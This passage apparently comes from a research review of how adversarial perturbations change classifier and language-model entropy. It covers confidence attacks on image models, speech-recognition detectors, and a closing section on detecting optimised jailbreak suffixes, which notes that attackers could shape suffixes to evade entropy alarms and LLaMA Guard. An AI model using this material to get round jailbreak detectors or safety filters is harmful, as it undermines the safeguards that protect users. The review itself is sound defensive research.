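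These averages are compatible with Mukhoti and colleagues' proof, because a network can rank most inputs correctly and still get some wrong. They also come from images not chosen to fool the network, and Pearce and colleagues explicitly make no claim about adversarial examples. An attack can undo the filtering effect by strengthening the features of a wrong class in the image, as Ozbulak and colleagues' attacks did when they kept raising the leading logit.

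## Entropy changed on purpose while the predicted class stays the same

Small perturbations can raise or lower a classifier's output entropy across much of its possible range without changing the predicted class. A large change in entropy is therefore not evidence that an input has crossed a decision boundary.

### How entropy can move inside one region

Entropy depends on all the gaps between logits, so it can change while the highest logit stays in front. Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a logit of 6, a runner-up 3 and the other eight 0. Here are three changes that leave the same class in front:

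| Change | Logits | Logit margin | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, eight at 0 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Losing classes evened out | 6, nine at 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| Leader weakened | 3.1, 3, eight at 0 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Leader strengthened | 10, 3, eight at 0 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

The second and third rows have almost the same entropy, but only the third is close to a tie. Evening out the losing classes quadruples the entropy while the margin stays at 3.

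Entropy can in principle take any value from just above zero to just below $\ln K$ while the predicted class stays the same. But an attacker can't set each logit independently, so only experiments can show how far entropy moves within a small perturbation budget.

A model's maker can also change the output entropy without changing the image. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that one can always construct a network with lower confidence at chosen points and the same outputs elsewhere. Its practical version trains the network to be less confident in a chosen region but still predict the correct label there. High entropy in that region therefore may not mean that a decision boundary is nearby.

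### Reversing the order of confidence

This line of research began with Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). They perturbed ImageNet photographs so that networks became less confident in their correct predictions and more confident in their wrong ones. Accuracy stayed the same because no predicted label changed.

To measure the damage, they considered accepting only the most confident predictions. They computed the error rate among the accepted predictions for every possible share accepted, then averaged those rates. For EfficientNet-B0, which is 77.7 percent accurate, the average rose from 6.9 to 55.3 percent. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, little more than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

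A random order would give an average of 22.3 percent, the network's overall error rate. Ranking every wrong prediction above every right one would give 55.8 percent, so the attack reversed the order almost completely. Nearly all of the most confident fifth of predictions were wrong.

Those figures use the top probability as the measure of confidence, but entropy was no more robust. When Galil and El-Yaniv ranked predictions by the entropy of 30 averaged dropout runs, the attack raised the average error of another network, MobileNetV2, from 9.5 to 62 percent. The variance between runs, which is related to mutual information, was also vulnerable. An ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks resisted the attack better than a single one, but its advantage shrank as the attack budget grew. The average error was 13 percent for the ensemble and 27 percent for the single network at a budget of 0.0005, and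 51 and 56 percent at 0.005.

The attacker must know which predictions are correct, which is a practical weakness of the attack. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also tested attacks that don't need this knowledge because they either raise confidence on every image or lower it on every image. On CIFAR-100, these attacks lowered a ResNet-50's average top probability from 0.916 to 0.465 or raised it to 0.996, again without changing any predicted labels.

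They reported average confidence, which is enough to put bounds on the mean entropy. With a hundred classes, the mean entropy must have been between 0.09 and 0.67 nats on the clean images, at least 0.77 nats after the attack that lowered confidence, and at most about 0.05 nats after the attack that raised it. The first attack therefore raised the mean entropy above that of an even split between two classes (about 0.69 nats), and the second lowered it.

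Lowering confidence took fewer queries to the network than raising it. For images that started at about 0.90, an attacker needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it as far as possible, up to ten points. Softmax explains part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires changing the margin between the logits by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires changing the margin by 2.4.

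### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Entropy is also used to detect images unlike those in the training set. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits and measured its entropy on new digits and on notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. Before any attack, entropy was generally low for the digits and higher for the letters.

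Arce and colleagues then raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters. With perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, the two distributions nearly overlapped. A user who kept only the images with the lowest entropy would have had much lower accuracy than before, whatever share they kept. As with confidence, raising entropy was easier than lowering it. They limited the size of the perturbation but did not require the label to stay the same, so some of the digits may have changed class.

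Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, worked only on lowering entropy for unfamiliar images. Their attack strengthened whichever class was already leading, which tends to preserve the label. They tested networks trained on MNIST with notMNIST letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers. The table gives the mean entropy before and after the attack:

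| Method | Letters | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.83 → 0.09 | 1.26 → 1.05 |
| SNGP | 1.22 → 0.23 | 1.04 → 0.04 |
| DUQ | 1.29 → 1.02 | 1.32 → 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.34 |
| Deep ensemble, adversarially trained | 0.72 → 0.58 | 1.30 → 1.03 |

DUE and SNGP attach a neural network to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. DUQ estimates uncertainty from the distance between an image's features and the centre of each class.

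DUE had the largest proportional fall on letters and the smallest on house numbers. If a user rejected every prediction with confidence below 0.9, the attack would cut DUE's rejection rate from 69 to 1 percent for letters, but only from 95 to 81 percent for house numbers. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another. The two tests used different networks, training sets and budgets, so we can't tell from them why DUE's resistance differed between them.

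The ensembles' smaller drops in entropy are also hard to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues attacked them in one step and the other models in ten. At the largest budget, the ordinary ensemble's entropy on house numbers rose to 0.68. The single large step may have overshot, as can happen with FGSM.

### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training makes predicted labels harder to flip. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that it also makes entropy harder to manipulate, and that no separate defence is needed.

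Their analysis starts with an image that belongs to class A with probability $z$ and to class B otherwise. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads to an output of $z$ for class A. If an attacker can reduce the probability of either class by $\beta$, the best output under adversarial training becomes

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\beta)\left(z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The output moves towards 1/2, so its entropy rises. For example, with $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability falls to 0.86 and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.40 nats.

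Ledda and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker must reduce entropy by more to bring it down to a given level, because it starts higher. They also conclude that raising entropy to the maximum requires reaching the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder.

The theorem covers only the entropy of clean images, though, and doesn't limit how much a perturbation can change it. A higher starting entropy is also closer to the maximum. An attacker may not need to reach the maximum, since entropy barely changes close to a tie. With more than two classes, evening out the probabilities of the losing classes can raise entropy without bringing the input closer to a tie. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

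They also tested 23 adversarially trained models, using 8,000 images for each dataset. For each image, they measured the span between the highest and lowest entropy their attacks could reach. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the mean span was 0.34 to 0.92 nats for 14 of the 15 models. The other model had a mean span of 0.15 nats, but they considered this figure unreliable because the model's design can hide useful gradients from an attacker. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the mean spans were 1.35 to 2.27 nats.

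These spans are still large, covering 15 to 40 percent of the possible range of entropy on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 33 percent on ImageNet. All 23 models were defended, so the spans don't show how much adversarial training reduced the problem. A model that is underconfident on every image can also have a small span because its logits are small.

How well a model resisted label flips did not reliably predict how well it resisted changes in entropy. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest entropy span, 0.92 nats, kept 64 percent accuracy under attack, while one with a span of 0.34 nats kept 52 percent.

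The same paper tested six of the models on unfamiliar images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Before the attack, entropy separated these images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. The attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, which reduced the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models. For the sixth, the AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the unfamiliar images now tended to have lower entropy than the CIFAR-10 images.

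In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet, perturbations of at most 2/255 raised an undefended network's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent without changing any predicted class. For an adversarially trained network, the worst of four such attacks raised it from 9.0 to 13.5 percent.

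That is a clear benefit, but an adversarially trained network can be poorly calibrated before any attack. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error started at 20.7 percent, higher than the ordinary network's 18.8 percent under the worst attack.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the budget. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0. At a budget of 0.0005, its average error was 14 percent, compared with 29 percent for the ordinary version. At 0.005, its average error was 57 percent, compared with 55 percent, so the advantage had disappeared. They suggest that adversarial training focuses on perturbations large enough to cross a decision boundary rather than the smaller ones that are enough to disturb confidence.

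*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also reports that perturbations aimed at entropy hurt an adversarially trained model nominally robust to standard attacks. Tests with standard attacks therefore can't show whether a model withstands attacks on its entropy. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's uncertainty scores had an AUROC of 0.868 on clean images and 0.777 under 100-step PGD, but that attack targeted the label.

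### Detection rates and guarantees

An attacker who knows that a detector uses confidence or entropy can adapt the attack accordingly, so detection rates measured against uninformed attackers are probably too optimistic.

Even detectors that use other signals can do worse when the attack's goal changes. Obadinma and colleagues tested one based on Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's internal features with those of the training classes. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.998 against an ordinary attack that used only the network's outputs. It fell to 0.902 when the attack lowered confidence without changing labels, and to 0.781 when it raised confidence. On traffic signs, however, three detectors still scored between 0.87 and 0.99 against label-preserving versions of PGD.

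A certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. It can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that the label won't change within a certain radius. Earlier researchers extended this guarantee to upper and lower limits on the top probability.

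Emde and colleagues used those limits to study the worst case for a whole set of images. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The score is worst when every correct prediction has its lowest permitted confidence and every wrong one has its highest.

Calibration error has no such simple solution, so they estimated the worst case with a numerical search, which could miss a worse combination. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the estimated worst-case error was 10.9 percent at a Euclidean radius of 0.05 and 56.4 percent at a radius of 1. Further training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration reduced these figures to about 10.0 and 47.1 percent. The guarantees were therefore useful mainly for very small perturbations.

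Limits on the top probability also limit entropy, though loosely. If a ten-class model's top probability must stay between 0.90 and 0.99, its entropy can still be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.54 nats, depending on the top probability and how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

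## Entropy over sequences: speech recognition and language models

An image classifier produces one set of probabilities per image. A speech recogniser produces one for every short slice of audio, and a language model produces one for every position in a text, over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Each recording or text therefore has a series of entropies rather than one. The information they give about an attack depends on how a detector combines them and on what the competing tokens mean.

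### From one entropy to many

Suppose an attacked clip has 50 slices, 48 with an entropy of 0.05 nats and two with 1.5, while every slice of a clean clip has 0.10. The maximum entropy clearly separates the clips (1.5 versus 0.10), but the mean is nearly the same for both (0.108 versus 0.10). The attacked clip has the lower median (0.05 versus 0.10), so by that measure it looks less uncertain.

Large vocabularies also weaken the relationship between entropy and the margin. Suppose a model with 21,128 tokens gives the leading token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy is 1.32 nats, almost twice that of a tie between two tokens, even though the leading token's logit is about 12 higher than any other.

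A tie for the highest probability still implies an entropy of at least $\ln 2$, but the tie is now between tokens. If a reply is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", the entropy is 0.693 nats, and the model will probably help either way. If the two candidates are "Sure" and "Sorry", the entropy is the same, but the model may be equally likely to help or refuse. Many texts count as help and many as refusal, so no single pair of logits defines the boundary between them.

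*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) points out that attacks on image classifiers usually work on a single, fixed output distribution, whereas an attack on generated text has to steer a sequence of them. In the paper's experiments, PGD attacks on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, couldn't control the output precisely.

### Speech recognition in 2020 and 2023

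Early results on speech supported the claim that attacks raise entropy. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser for spoken digits. A small network assigned each slice of audio to one of 95 states, and a decoder found the most plausible sequence of digits. The attacker chose a random sequence of one to five digits, worked out which state each slice should have, and used PGD to alter the audio so that the network would assign those states.

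The detector took the highest entropy of any slice and compared it with a normal distribution fitted to 1,000 clean clips. It could flag unusually low values as well as high ones, but attacked clips clearly tended to have higher entropy. The table gives AUROCs for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked clips at two perturbation budgets:

| Network | Entropy, budget 0.02 | Entropy, budget 0.05 | Mutual information, 0.02 | Mutual information, 0.05 |
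|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.989 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.991 | 0.978 | 0.411 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.462 | 0.794 |

Entropy was the only measure that worked on every network. Mutual information did slightly better than entropy on the ensemble at the larger budget, but it was no better than guessing with dropout. Smith and Gal found the reverse for iterative attacks on images.

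In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) tested full speech rather than digits, using seven recognisers for English, Italian, German and Mandarin. They computed six features, including entropy, from the output at each time step and summarised each over time by its mean, median, maximum or minimum. Against targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, mean entropy had an average AUROC of 0.987 and maximum entropy 0.981, but minimum entropy only 0.770.

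The best feature, by a margin of 0.0001, was the median probability of all the tokens, averaged over time. Pizarro and colleagues could not explain why it worked so well. It may be because the median, like entropy, responds to probability spreading into the thousands of unlikely tokens.

They used this median feature for most of their other tests. It was much worse at detecting untargeted attacks, which only have to make the transcript wrong. The average AUROC was 0.866 for PGD, 0.898 for an attack that removes some of the sound's frequencies, and 0.597 for a genetic algorithm that changed relatively few words. These scores don't measure entropy directly, but they show that near-perfect detection of targeted attacks doesn't always extend to untargeted ones.

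An attacker who knew about the detector could also defeat it. Mean entropy was the best feature for one Mandarin recogniser, but when Pizarro and colleagues adapted the attack to bring mean entropy back to its average for clean speech, the AUROC fell to 0.375. The adapted attack's noise, however, was on average stronger than the speech. In a similar test against the median feature, comparing transcripts before and after noise filtering distinguished attacked clips from clean ones with an average accuracy of about 92 percent.

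### Why attacked speech has higher entropy

PGD on images often ends in confident errors, but the entropies in speech are high. One possible reason is that a targeted attack on speech has to produce the right token or state at every step with a single perturbation, while a targeted attack on an image only has to make one class score highest. A small rise in uncertainty per step can then become obvious over a whole clip. Suppose 0.1 percent of steps in clean clips and 2 percent in attacked clips exceed some entropy limit. If steps were independent, a 100-step clip would have at least one step over the limit about 10 percent of the time when clean and 87 percent of the time when attacked.

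Entropy also depends on the type of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack on speech tightens its limit on the noise in stages, which tends to leave the clip at a point where the target transcript scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. Minimum-distance attacks on images leave high entropy for the same reason. This can't explain the 2020 results, because Däubener and colleagues used PGD with a fixed budget. Their entropy scores were slightly higher at the smaller budget for all four networks, which would fit entropy falling as the budget grows, but the differences were at most 0.013.

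The decoder may also contribute. It favours sequences that are consistent over time, so it can output the target digits even if the network's predictions are uncertain for some slices. Some attacks were also incomplete. On the three networks designed to measure uncertainty, the recogniser got only 40 to 70 percent of the target words right at the larger budgets. The ordinary network was much easier to control, yet entropy still detected attacks on it with an AUROC of 0.989, so incomplete attacks can't be the whole explanation. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

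### An alarm for optimised prompts

Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks, which try to get a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. One method adds a suffix to a harmful request and optimises the suffix's tokens until the model complies. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for such suffixes while the model processes the prompt, before it generates a reply.

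At each position, the model gives probabilities for the prompt's next token, and the detector computes their entropy $H_t$. It compares this with entropies from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user's message. If $m$ is the median of those entropies and $s$ is 1.4826 times their median distance from $m$, the standardised entropy is

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{s}$$

Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. The detector then keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), that can't fall below zero:

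$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Here is an example with $m = 2$, $s = 1$ and a threshold of 8:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text: entropy | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless text: running total | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Suffix: entropy | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Suffix: running total | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

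The harmless text has the highest single entropy value, but its running total soon falls. The suffix triggers the alarm at its sixth token because its entropy stays above the baseline.

The usual alternative to entropy is perplexity, which depends on how improbable the prompt's actual tokens are, whereas entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its predictions before it sees the next token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the prompt continues with a different one, entropy is low even though the actual token was very improbable.

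Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six open models with 1,012 attacked prompts from five attack families. The oldest, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), often produces gibberish, while several newer ones aim for fluent text. The 1,012 harmless prompts came in equal numbers from two question-and-instruction datasets, and the researchers sampled them so that their perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt was therefore useless by design, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.51. A stronger rival, windowed perplexity, uses the most surprising block of tokens. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

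| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy alarm, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy alarm, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67 on this evenly split test, so judging by the scores, detection is useful but far from reliable. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80 percent of flagged prompts were attacks, and in all of those the detector triggered inside the suffix.

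In a separate, smaller test on the same model, the alarm caught 83 to 84 percent of attacks and flagged 18 to 29 percent of harmless prompts, depending on the harmless prompts' perplexity. Even at the 18 percent rate, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about one in 200 flagged prompts would be an attack.

The alarm may be more useful for deciding when to run a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues placed it in front of LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. They tested it on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2 percent were attacks. It avoided 42 percent of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard. The share of attacks caught fell from 85 to 82 percent, while precision rose from 77 to 81 percent.

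Most of the benefit comes from accumulating evidence over tokens, and surprise worked better than entropy as that evidence. On LLaMA-2-7B, running totals of each token's surprise gave an F1 of 0.874, compared with 0.818 for entropy. Scoring single tokens gave 0.734 for surprise and 0.699 for entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

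The detector needs no training, but its threshold was chosen using known attacks. When one attack family was held out for testing, the average F1 fell below 0.5, and windowed perplexity scored about the same. Much of that drop may be because each test had fewer attacks. A detector that catches 84 percent of attacks and flags 22 percent of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.82 when half the prompts are attacks, but only 0.57 with 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts.

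The method also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it covers only suffixes added to the user's message. Harmless prompts unlike those used for calibration could cause more false alarms. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may design suffixes that keep entropy close to the baseline. Some of the GCG suffixes in their test had been optimised to evade LLaMA Guard rather than the entropy alarm.

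### Prompt entropy is not distance to a boundary

The alarm measures uncertainty about how the prompt itself will continue. The harmless prompt "My favourite colour is" has many plausible continuations, so its entropy may be high even though there is no risk of a harmful answer. A predictable prompt can have low entropy throughout while the model is still near the boundary between refusing and answering.

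Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest a different reason for high entropy in suffixes. Where many next tokens are plausible, an attacker has more choices that keep the text fluent. High entropy would then be a side effect of needing those choices to optimise the suffix, whether or not the prompt is close to changing the model's answer.

They don't report how entropy changes with the number of optimisation steps. Their curves plot the running total against position in the prompt. After the suffix begins, the total rises rapidly for GCG and more slowly for fluent attacks. This doesn't show that entropy itself rises along the suffix, since in the example above the total climbs from 1.5 to 9 while entropy stays at 3.5 nats.

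The attacks' objectives give no general reason to expect entropy to rise with each step. GCG's objective is to make a chosen reply more likely, and it doesn't include the entropy of the prompt's tokens. AutoDAN also optimises for readable suffixes with low perplexity, which could lower entropy.

### Entropy in the reply and inside the model

The first token of the reply is a closer parallel to an image classifier's output. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the first token's entropy for 1,000 harmless and attacked prompts and found it was higher for the attacked ones. Harmless prompts usually had only one or two likely first tokens, fewer than attacked prompts.

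These were finished attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether entropy rose and fell as the attacker optimised each prompt. Attackers usually try to make a particular opening to the reply more likely, and if they pushed its probability close to one, first-token entropy would fall close to zero. For detection, Candogan and colleagues train a classifier on the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the reply's first five positions, rather than relying on entropy alone.

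*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses low confidence in the first token as a sign of a jailbreak prompt. It widens the confidence gap between harmless and jailbreak prompts by adding a short affirmative instruction before the prompt and adjusting the temperature. As with image classes, changing the temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident output.

Entropy inside the network is a less consistent signal. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) applied the final output layer to hidden states partway through three language models, which gives a rough next-token distribution at each depth. Mean entropy separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.617, 0.669 and 0.889. The trend in entropy along the prompt separated them more consistently, with AUROCs of 0.793 to 0.826, but for harmful requests entropy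 trended downward in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and upward in Gemma-7b.

The trend seems to reflect how a prompt is written more than whether it is harmful. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the average AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.42. They tested collections of harmful requests rather than optimised suffixes, and did not check whether the models complied.

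For models that take images as well as text, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that perturbing the images increased entropy, and that most of the increases were statistically significant. This result alone doesn't show how entropy changes when an attacker optimises the perturbation to produce a particular text.

Semantic entropy comes closer to measuring indecision between answers. It requires sampling several replies, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, so "Sure" and "Certainly" count as the same outcome if they lead to the same answer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project based on the hypothesis that jailbreak prompts create a conflict between safety training and instruction-following, which makes replies inconsistent. If five of ten replies comply and five refuse, the entropy is 0.693 nats. If all ten comply with the jailbreak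 in the same way, the entropy is zero, as it is for a harmless question with one clear answer.
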